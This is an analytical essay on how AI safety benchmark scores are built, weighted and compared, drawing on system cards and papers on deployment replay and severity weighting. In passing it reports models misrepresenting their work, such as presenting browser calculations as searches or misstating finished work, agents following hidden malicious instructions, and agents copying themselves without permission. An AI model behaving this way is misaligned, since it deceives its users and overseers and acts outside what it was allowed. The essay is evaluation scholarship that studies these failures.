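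OpenAI introduced the replacement, Production Benchmarks, with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with software tools. "Production" is the industry's word for real use by customers. The new items are multi-turn conversations that are closer to what users write, and their harmful purpose is less obvious than in the old requests.

OpenAI published both sets of scores for four models. The table shows three of them: GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024; o4-mini, which reasons before it answers; and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The new set splits self-harm into two categories, so the table gives the mean of their scores.

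| Category | GPT-4o: old set | GPT-4o: new set | o4-mini: old set | o4-mini: new set | gpt-oss-120b: old set | gpt-oss-120b: new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 98.3% | 57.3% | 99.1% | 65.8% | 100% | 69.2% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 100% | 63.3% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% | 81.7% |
| Sexual content about minors | 100% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 86.2% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Self-harm | 100% | 79.2% | 100% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 93.0% |
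| Plain average of all categories | 99.1% | 81.2% | 98.7% | 82.6% | 99.4% | 88.2% |

On violent wrongdoing, all four models scored 100% on the old set and between 63% and 85% on the new one. The gap between the best and worst average scores was 1.4 points on the old set and 7 points on the new one, though comparing averages is rougher because the old set has eight categories and the new one has eleven. GPT-4o also scored slightly above o4-mini on the old set but below it on the new one.

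Even the new average hides large differences between categories. GPT-4o beat o4-mini in six of the eleven categories, but it did far worse on violent wrongdoing and on requests for self-harm instructions. If those two categories each counted five times as much as the others, o4-mini's lead would grow from 1.4 points to 8.8.

OpenAI deserves credit for replacing a test on which its models averaged about 98% or more, because keeping it would have made the company look safer. It also published results from both tests for the same models, so readers could see that the lower scores came from a harder test rather than worse models.

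OpenAI has continued to retire easy tests. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it dropped two tests that recent models had saturated. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other text that an AI agent reads. The tests it kept are now close to saturation as well. Near the top of the scale, failure rates are more informative than pass rates. On one of the remaining tests, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose only 3.6 points, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18.

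### The same model with two different scores

The next table shows scores on the new set for OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The first two score columns come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The other three come from the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card, for which OpenAI retested GPT-5.1.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1, tested again | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
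|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 86.5% | 86.0% | 83.7% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.4% | 93.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Harassment | 81.5% | 74.7% | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Hate | 88.3% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Violence | 94.6% | 93.0% | 85.5% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| Sexual content | 90.6% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 96.1% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content about minors | 95.3% | 90.1% | 91.3% | 99.1% | 96.6% |
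| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% on violence in the earlier card and 85.5% in the later one. GPT-5.4's score of 83.1% is about 10 points below the earlier figure but only 2.4 points below the later one. OpenAI explains that it tests the latest version of each older model and that results vary somewhat between runs. The prompts or the grader may also have changed.

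Scores shifted more for the Instant models, OpenAI's faster ones. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 85.3% on non-violent wrongdoing when it came out, but in the GPT-5.3 Instant card, OpenAI reported 65.6% for the same model on a category with almost the same name. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.1%, which is 26.5 points above the newer figure for GPT-5.1 Instant and 6.8 above the original. If OpenAI made the category harder between the two cards, the 26.5-point lead would be the fairer comparison, because both models would have faced the same prompts.

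OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare its latest results directly with scores from earlier cards. It reran older models for comparison instead, and reported that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across its safety evaluations. This is the right way to compare two neighbouring models, but outsiders can't see a long-run trend unless OpenAI keeps a fixed set of prompts and continues to report results on it.

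Parts of the harder set have also become easy. Every model in the table scored 100% on extremism, and GPT-5.4 scored 100% on non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-4o had scored only 57.3%. But GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2 in six of the nine categories that OpenAI listed.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In longer conversations, Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, but its answers about reducing the harm of risky behaviour were sometimes longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. The difference between the two models was clearer in a new set of multi-turn conversations about elections, where Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses. Anthropic described the results of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on its standard safety tests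 as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5.

### What happens when past failures become the test

OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent average use. A test made of past failures leaves out most of the conversations that models handle well, so it makes a model look less safe than it is, which is the opposite of the bias that easy items create.

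Building a new test from the prompts a model failed can also make the model appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 prompts, and the model fails each one at random 10% of the time. The tester keeps the 100 or so prompts that the model failed as the new test. The model scored 0% on these prompts in the first run, but it will pass about 90% of them if the tester runs it again, because each prompt still has only a 10% chance of producing a failure.

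Real prompts differ in how often they cause failures. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model fails prompt $i$ on one attempt. A tester who tries every prompt once and keeps the failures will keep prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, so prompts with a high $p_i$ are more likely to get into the test. With a large number of prompts, the unchanged model's failure rate on a second run is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p}.$$

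This is the same covariance formula as for a value-weighted score, with each prompt's chance of failure as its weight. If every prompt has the same chance of failure, the variance is zero and the retest failure rate is 10%. If 100 prompts always fail and the other 900 never do, the rate is 100% and the model scores 0% both times.

Most tests probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose a model always fails 50 prompts, fails another 500 a tenth of the time and never fails the remaining 450. After the first run, the tester keeps only the prompts the model failed, which are the 50 it always fails and about 50 of the 500. On the second run, the unchanged model fails the first 50 again and about five of the others, so it passes about 45%.

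Developers can avoid this false gain by rerunning the older model on the finished test and comparing the new model with that result instead of the original failures, as OpenAI does. A rerun can also show how persistent the failures are. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a set of difficult mental-health conversations on which its August model scored 27.3% and its October model 92.6%. When it tested both again for the GPT-5.1 card, they scored 25.1% and 94.4%. If most of the August model's failures had been bad luck, its scores would have been much higher, so the improvement on these conversations was real.

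Rerunning doesn't remove the other bias, which comes from choosing prompts that one model failed. Suppose an old model and a new model each fail 100 of 1,000 prompts every time, with ten failures in common. They are equally safe by count. But if the tester builds a new test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model scores 0% on every run, while the new model scores 90% because the test includes only ten of its failures.

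A tester could fix this by including the failures of both models. Each model would then pass 90 of the 190 prompts, or 47%. But before release, a developer doesn't know how its new model fails in real use, while millions of users have already looked for the old model's faults.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra. One test uses a fixed list of prompts written by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 were therefore expected to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data, so familiarity is a less likely explanation for Astra's high scores, but that attacker was also instructed to defeat older models. A second test is fairer to the older models because its attackers respond to the answers of the model being tested. For a budget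 of $n$ attempts, a model passes only if it resists all $n$.

A model can score worse than its predecessor on a hard test and still do better in everyday use. On conversations designed to reveal unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 78.5%, down from 81.2% for GPT-5 Thinking. But when OpenAI compared the two models in live use, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be true because the designed conversations are typically very long and contain bad behaviour from past models in the earlier turns, so they resemble a worst case that few users reach.

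### Choices behind a published score

A developer makes several decisions before it publishes a safety score, and each could favour its new model. Outsiders would see only some of these decisions.

| Choice | How it could favour the new model | Could an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Use prompts that older models fail and the new one happens to pass | Hardly, while the prompts are private |
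| Category weights | Merge weak categories, split strong ones or publish only an average | Yes, if the developer publishes every category and explains changes |
| Judge | Use a more lenient grader or a looser policy | Rarely, without seeing the answers |
| Model version and settings | Test a more cautious version than the one customers get | Partly, by testing the released model on other prompts |
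| Sets to drop | Retire a test because of a bad result | Yes, by comparing successive cards |

Merging test categories changes their weights, which can raise an average score even when the model's answers stay the same. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged "hate" with "harassment" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore". Applying the same merger to GPT-5.4's scores, with equal weight for both categories within it, would raise the plain average of its nine categories from 93.6% to 94.4%. OpenAI announced the merger and gave a sensible reason for it, but a reader who calculates averages from successive cards could easily mistake the increase for progress.

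The judge is the hardest choice to check. Nguyen and colleagues could find out why two judges disagreed widely about a jailbreak on AdvBench because they had the model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish the answers behind their scores. In earlier cards, OpenAI's main measure was the share of outputs that weren't unsafe. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it is the "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. Outsiders can't work out how many answers changed from pass to fail under the new measure.

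Test settings can raise or lower a model's safety score. OpenAI tests its models without the additional safeguards it uses in ChatGPT, so the published scores may understate the safety of the whole product. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own site, where standing safety instructions accompany every conversation, than when outside software called the model without them. Either score can be accurate, but a customer building an app on the bare model would want the lower one.

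Small differences can also be noise, and developers haven't always given readers a way to tell. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant improved on this by marking differences that were statistically significant under an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which two models disagree. If a new model fixes 12 of the old one's failures but introduces 4 of its own, the test calculates the probability that 16 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 7.7%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference wouldn't count as significant. By this test, OpenAI found a significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant only on gore and sexual content. OpenAI needed item-by-item results for both models to run the test, and an outsider would need the same results to look for selective effort.

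None of these cards documents a developer deliberately inflating a safety score, and neither do the studies of AdvBench, HarmBench, HELM Safety and R-Judge. This offers limited reassurance, because the developers write the cards and keep the prompts. But the cards include many results that a company trying only to look good would have left out. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.1 Thinking had regressed on harassment, hate and sexual content. According to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI also disclosed that it had found regressions in jailbreak resistance in those two models, released in November 2026, and had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Such an adjustment is ordinary safety work, but if a developer then measured the model on the same prompts that had revealed the problem, the new score would no longer be independent evidence.

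### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can sample prompts from real use instead of choosing difficult ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and deception, such as lying about using a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is a forecast of how often it will occur after release.

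That forecast can be proved wrong, unlike a score on a private test, because OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations once the model is in use and compares the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates used to check them, although they had updated the method after the model came out. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

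They also compared how well the replay and OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" evaluations predict real behaviour. The Challenging Prompts scores in the system cards are based on conversations that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the system-card scores did so in 7.

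Seven out of 13 is about what tossing a coin would give. With so few cases, the true accuracy of the system-card scores could be anywhere from about 25% to 80%, so they may be of some use. Still, the result, which OpenAI published about its own scores, is a serious reason not to read a higher score on a failure-based test as a lower failure rate in everyday use. The difficult prompts can still be useful, because their main purpose is to test severe cases that ordinary users seldom produce.

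The forecasts of exact rates were useful but rough. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company gives a median error of 1.5 times. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would thus be about 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as high. (In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search.)

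Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay and the real product, such as tools that behaved slightly differently. They estimate that with a perfect imitation of the product, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 times. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an imitation more easily than predict what users will ask next.

However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one, did about as well overall. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects. The replay was also closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most, but nobody can know before release which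 ones they will be.

The graders are another limitation. OpenAI uses the same ones before and after release, so if they consistently miss a kind of harm, it will be missing from both the forecast and the check, and the two can still agree perfectly. A good forecast shows that the replay resembled real use, but the graders may still have missed some failures.

The sample also includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excludes business accounts, temporary chats, requests from outside software, and conversations with attached files. The replay generates only one reply per conversation, so it misses cases where the model would comply only after the user persisted for several more turns. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, using a language model to simulate the software tools' responses.

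The most important gap in the replay is rare disasters. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing even one. Across hundreds of millions of conversations, the same failure would happen dozens of times. OpenAI therefore presents the replay as a supplement to difficult prompts and deliberate attacks.

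Outsiders can't obtain OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try to make the same kind of predictions from public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were worse, as one would expect from old and mostly short chats. About 95% of them fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' tests of three GPT-5 models, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

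The errors for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern agents, such as misrepresenting finished work, were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains very few conversations in which a model uses tools or works through a long task, so it provides little evidence of how agents fail.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of these conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour, and the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973. This is surprising because the conversations were ordinary chats from years ago, while Petri's scenarios involve deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may detect a general tendency to behave well. They also suggest that common, minor failures might dominate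 Petri's overall score too, in which case neither ranking would be much use for judging rare and dangerous failures.

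## Weighting safety failures by severity and exposure

If common, minor failures can dominate a score, the natural remedy is to give serious failures more weight. The UK rules on late invoices could weight each invoice by its amount in pounds. Harmful answers from an AI model have no such figure, but they could be weighted by severity, meaning how much damage an answer could do, and by exposure, meaning how often users ask for something harmful and get it.

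Few safety benchmarks weight failures by severity or exposure. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as an industry standard or an AI company's usage policy. In the other 22, the levels come from the benchmark authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated basis.

### Multiplying failure rates by how often people ask

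Yu and colleagues demonstrate a way to add exposure, using results from AIR 2024, a benchmark that draws its categories from government regulations and company policies. If a model refuses a share $r_k$ of the harmful requests in category $k$, and such requests make up a share $q_k$ of real queries, the estimated exposure is

$$E_k = (1 - r_k)\,q_k.$$

The frequencies come from WildChat, the collection of volunteered chats that Sheahan and Carroll used for their forecasts. The model is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the results illustrate the method and don't describe current models.

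| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The last two rows differ from the paper's main table, which swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The table gives violence a refusal rate of 80.6%, a frequency of 0.79% and a result of about 1,150 per 100,000, but the first two figures give only 153. It gives sexual content a refusal rate of 84.8%, a frequency of 5.93% and a result of 120, but the product is 901. The frequencies match those in *WildChat* (2024), and the full results in the paper's appendix show that the other figures are in the wrong rows, although swapping the frequencies would also fix the arithmetic. The mistake makes violence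 look like the largest source of exposure, when sexual content is nearly ten times larger.

The refusal rates all lie between 80% and 98%, but the estimated exposures differ by a factor of about 1,000. Sexual content accounts for 90% of the total, so a score weighted this way would mostly measure one category.

Yu and colleagues' method preserves the ranking of models within a single category but can change the ranking on the total, contrary to what they write. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on average across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B 82.9%. But adding up the exposures gives about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for Opus and 1,370 for Llama. Llama's total is lower because it refused more of the sexual requests.

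The frequencies are also uncertain. WildChat warns that its anonymous service may have attracted people who wanted toxic content. It also reports that the same moderation filter flagged only 0.08% of ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to publish, for sexual content and 0.06% for violence. With those frequencies, Haiku's estimated exposure for sexual content drops from 1,150 to 16 per 100,000, less than twice the figure for violence. ShareGPT's rate for self-harm rounds to zero, so a score with these weights would ignore self-harm.

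Another weakness is that the filter and the benchmark measure different things. A filter may flag a violent short story, while a benchmark includes requests for help with extremism, and a model can reasonably treat the two differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and say they want to show the size of the effect, not to estimate risk precisely.

### Rare disasters and common nuisances

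Exposure leaves out how bad each failure is. Writing $f_k$ for the failure rate $1-r_k$ and $s_k$ for the harm that one failure does, the expected harm per query is

$$H = \sum_k f_k\, q_k\, s_k.$$

Severity and exposure can rank failures differently. Suppose that out of a million queries, 50,000 ask for mildly offensive content and 10 ask for serious help with a weapon. A model that complies with 20% of the first group and 10% of the second produces 10,000 mild failures and one dangerous one. Weighting by exposure alone gives the mild failures 10,000 times as much total weight, even though the weapons failure is more severe. Fixing the weapons failure prevents more expected harm only if it is more than 10,000 times as harmful as a single mild failure.

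A five-point severity scale can't express a ratio like that. If the mild answers get a 1 and the weapons answer gets a 5, the mild failures still count for 2,000 times as much in total. The grades also may not be true quantities, since usually nobody has shown that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. *CRAB-H* (2026), a scheme for certifying healthcare robots, avoids arithmetic on such grades for this reason.

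Mild weights can leave a score almost unchanged. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gave questions about life safety a weight of 3, compliance questions a weight of 2 and general questions a weight of 1. These weights changed the error rate by about 4%, when the most they could have changed it was about 17%.

Realistic severities can vary enormously even within one kind of harm. Yu and colleagues estimated that copyright failures might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users roughly $10,000 a year. They multiplied the platform's yearly queries by the frequency of jailbreak prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright items, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment, and a typical US court award of about $32,000. Using an award two standard deviations lower or higher, on a logarithmic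 scale, changes the estimate to about $100 or about $1 million.

The typical award also understates the expected cost, which depends on the mean, because a few huge awards pull the mean up. If the awards roughly follow a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 13 times the median. There are 202 recorded copyright awards to work from, but no comparable record for estimating the average for AI-assisted weapons attacks.

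### Who could set the weights

People who deal with the consequences of failures are an obvious choice to set severity weights. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), on software that interprets air traffic control messages, includes a survey asking controllers to rate different mistakes separately from 0 to 10, such as a wrong altitude or a wrong radio frequency. Controllers know what such mistakes lead to, but experts on AI misuse have much less experience of the disasters they would be rating.

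Different groups also judge the same answers differently. Yu and colleagues cite research in which men rated AI responses as less toxic than women did. A single severity weight therefore reflects some people's judgement more than others', and benchmark developers should report whose judgement they used.

Developers have the best data on exposure because they can see what users ask, but they also have the most to gain from favourable weights. A sensible split would have developers supply frequencies that an auditor can check and somebody else set the severities.

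Yu and colleagues weighted failures by both severity and exposure in a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with US teenagers. They took frequencies from a national survey of young people. For severity, experts converted the four levels of a clinical scale to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol.

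Popularity accounts for that difference. The estimate assumes 46,200 such conversations a month for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,300 for Claude Sonnet 5. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.6 Sol did better by this measure. The total burden is useful to a public health agency, but the burden per conversation is better for choosing a model because it doesn't fall simply when fewer people use the model.

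Each answer must also be graded for severity, often by another language model. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, compared an AI judge's labels with Reynolds's own on 54 answers. Agreement ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the type of label, but the judge matched none of the labels on answers that Reynolds had marked as risky. With only 18 test items and one human labeller, the study is weak evidence about AI judges in general, but it shows that high overall agreement can hide errors on the few severe answers, which would carry most of the weight in a severity-weighted score.

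If the grading is accurate, a severity scale can reveal failures that a pass-fail score misses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested AI agents against hidden malicious instructions. A filter on the agents' tools cut the attack success rate to zero, but in 2% of runs the agents still took a consequential action by another route.

### Weights chosen after the results

Someone who sees the results before choosing the weights can often choose which model ranks first. If model A beats model B in even one category, putting enough weight on that category will place A ahead. A company could defend either equal weights, which put Claude 3 Opus ahead of Llama 3 8B, or weights based on WildChat frequencies, which put Llama ahead.

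The simplest protection is to publish the weights before testing. Another is to rank systems under several sets of weights. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for AI systems that control robots, recommends using at least three sets and reporting any reversals in the ranking.

Sometimes the weights don't matter much. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) scored the risk that AI agents copy themselves without permission, and tested three weightings of frequency and severity on five models. The high-risk models stayed high-risk and the low-risk ones stayed low-risk under all three. However, the weight on severity ranged only from 50% to 70%, so a more extreme weighting might have changed the order.

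*CAPE* (2026), which ranks software vulnerabilities by urgency, used a more demanding sensitivity test. Raising or lowering any one weight by half left the ranking nearly the same in a typical case. But halving either of two weights noticeably reordered the vulnerabilities in more than a third of the 30 cases, which would not have been visible if only the typical effect had been reported.

### Fewer effective items

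Unequal weights also make a score noisier, because a few items decide most of it. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted items that would be about as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the 100-item example with 80 items of weight 1 and 20 of weight 10, the weights add up to 280 and their squares to 2,080. The effective number of items is 280²/2,080, or about 38. If a model passes about half of the items, and they are a random sample of the requests it might face, the 95% margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to 16. (The formula assumes that results vary equally on heavy and light items.)

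Heavier weights reduce the effective number of items further. If the 20 dangerous items each had weight 1,000, the test would have about 20 effective items, and the other 80 would hardly affect the score. The formula gives 1.3 effective categories for the four WildChat frequencies.

Concentrating the weight on a few items also makes the score easier to inflate. In the 100-item example, the 20 heavy items hold 71% of the weight, so a developer that trained on only those 20 prompts could gain much of the score without making the model any safer on new prompts.

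A test could avoid unequal weights by including more items from the categories that matter more. Yu and colleagues suggest drawing prompts in proportion to how common they are in real use. That works well for common requests, but a set of 10,000 prompts in WildChat's proportions would include only about five on self-harm. For rare and severe harms, testers need to write many more items than a proportional sample would contain.

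### A coding test scored in dollars

SWE-Lancer, a 2025 test of programming skill from OpenAI, takes its weights from real payments, so its designers didn't need to invent them. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it contains over 1,400 freelance jobs from the website Upwork, worth more than $1 million in total. They range from small bug fixes to features worth up to $32,000. A model can therefore get one score for jobs completed and another for money earned.

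*SWE-Manager* (Tan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports both for a set of 198 coding jobs worth $189,300. All six models used the same simple agent software.

| Model | Jobs solved | Share of jobs | Money earned | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96 | 48.5% | $70,625 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 48.5% | $70,875 | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91 | 46.0% | $70,875 | 37.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 88 | 44.4% | $64,375 | 34.0% |
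| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 42.9% | $80,425 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69 | 34.8% | $45,625 | 24.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked fifth by number of jobs solved and first by money earned. The jobs it solved were worth $946 on average, close to the overall average of $956, while those GPT-5 solved were worth $736. Every model's share of the money was smaller than its share of jobs solved, which is expected if expensive jobs are harder. The gaps are therefore not evidence that anyone trained these models to target cheap jobs.

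The dollar scores are also noisy. Tan and colleagues built two systems that differed only in which model chose and refined the plan for each fix. Each solved 110 jobs, but one earned $86,625 and the other $69,875. Of these jobs, 91 were the same, so the $16,750 difference came from the 19 jobs that each system solved and the other did not.

In another part of SWE-Lancer, models pick the best of several proposed fixes. GPT-5 chose correctly in 117 of 265 cases and earned $99,875. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, chose correctly in 92 but earned $105,750. Luck on a few large payments seems a likelier explanation than better judgment on expensive jobs.

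Clients set these prices before anyone tested a model, so nobody could adjust them to suit the results. Prices also tend to rise with difficulty, because harder work takes longer. This helps because value-weighted scores reveal selective effort best when the most heavily weighted items are also the hard ones. But price is an imperfect measure of importance, since fixing a dangerous security flaw might take ten minutes and cost very little.

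Even for ordinary office work, real prices are hard to find. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations for *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. Only about 20% came with a price that someone had paid for similar work, and three experts estimated prices for the rest. GLM-5.2 had the highest average score, slightly ahead of Qwen3.7-Plus, but when tasks were weighted by price, Qwen3.7-Plus scored 14% higher than GLM-5.2. In safety testing, refusals to help with a weapon have no market price, so every weight would have to be estimated.

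### Reporting each category and the worst one

A benchmark can avoid most arguments about weights by reporting a result for each category, highlighting the lowest, and giving no total. In the 100-item example, the model starts by passing 70% of the easy items and 30% of the hard ones. Fixing 24 easy items leaves the lowest result at 30%, while fixing six hard items raises it to 60%. Fixing only easy items therefore doesn't improve the lowest result, provided that the dangerous items have their own category.

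*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted average, whatever the weights, can rank one system above another that does better on a critical category. For example, suppose weapons requests carry half of the total weight. A model that fails all of them and passes everything else scores 50%, ahead of a model that passes 40% of the requests in every category. The paper recommends first checking that each system is acceptable on every critical point, then using a total only to rank the acceptable systems.

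The Systemic Risk Index gives developers a score in each risk category as well as a total. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues built it from 19 public benchmarks to grade developers on four risks in the European Union's code of practice for AI (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). In one view of the dashboard, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai have almost the same total, 59.6 and 59.3. But xAI scores 41.4 on harmful manipulation, its lowest category, compared with 48.1 for Z.ai, and is 10 points ahead on cyberattacks.

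Emmerson and colleagues test each request under five conditions: four small changes, such as a new wording or a follow-up question, and a longer workplace scenario. The index has a separate "worst-case" setting that keeps only the lowest score for each request and then averages across requests. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50 and Llama's is 36.

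Chance can cause part of such a drop. A model that fails occasionally is less likely to pass every version of a request than any one of them, as with AdvBench's near-copies. The score doesn't drop if a model fails the same requests in every version, so the size of the drop indicates how inconsistent the model is.

Chance also affects the worst category's score. If a model has a true pass rate of 90% in each of ten categories, and each category has 20 items, the lowest of its ten scores will average about 79%. Scores vary most in small categories, so those categories are the most likely to come last. A benchmark that highlights the worst result should therefore show that result's margin of error.

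Harmful manipulation was the lowest-scoring category for seven of the nine developers in that view of the index, but some of those low scores may reflect faulty rewording of the test requests. When a person compared a sample of the reworded requests with the originals, only two thirds of those about manipulation still tested the same harm, compared with 79% to 96% in the other three categories.

Highlighting the lowest pass rate instead of weighting the categories still involves a judgement about severity, because it treats a 10% failure rate on rude jokes as equal to a 10% failure rate on nerve agents. A regulator could fix this by setting a separate limit for each category, much as engineers set target probabilities for dangerous failures in industrial equipment. People would still argue about the limits, but "no more than one failure in 1,000 weapons requests" is easier to debate and check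 than a weight of 10, and a good record in other categories can't make up for exceeding it.

Publishing the detail doesn't guarantee that readers will understand it. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and rate how well they understood it. Twenty were confident they knew what the scores meant, but only ten were confident they knew what the scores didn't represent.

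## An experiment in detecting selective behaviour from item-level answers

Weights and category limits depend on someone deciding in advance which failures matter most. Evaluators can also check whether the pattern of passes and failures behind a score is plausible for a model of that ability. Exam researchers use this idea to look for cheating. A candidate who fails easy questions but passes hard ones may have seen some answers in advance, whatever the total score.

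In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect selective behaviour from item-level answers on AI safety benchmarks. Two of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team detected most of the models they had told to be more cautious on only some items. However, the method would probably miss a developer that fixes easy items, and it could flag one that fixes hard items.

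### Three traits behind eight benchmarks

The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models to 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller set of traits that could explain why some of these abilities rise and fall together. One trait explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

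They call the first trait refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests (correlation 0.89), and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises over-refusal. The second trait is truthfulness. The third, which they call contextual harm, is based mainly on AdvBench and a set of health questions.

The third trait is the least certain. AdvBench and the health questions are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by matching strings of text, so they may group together partly because they share a crude scoring method. When the researchers fitted models directly to the individual items, two traits also did better than three on one standard criterion. They treat "at least two traits" as the firm conclusion.

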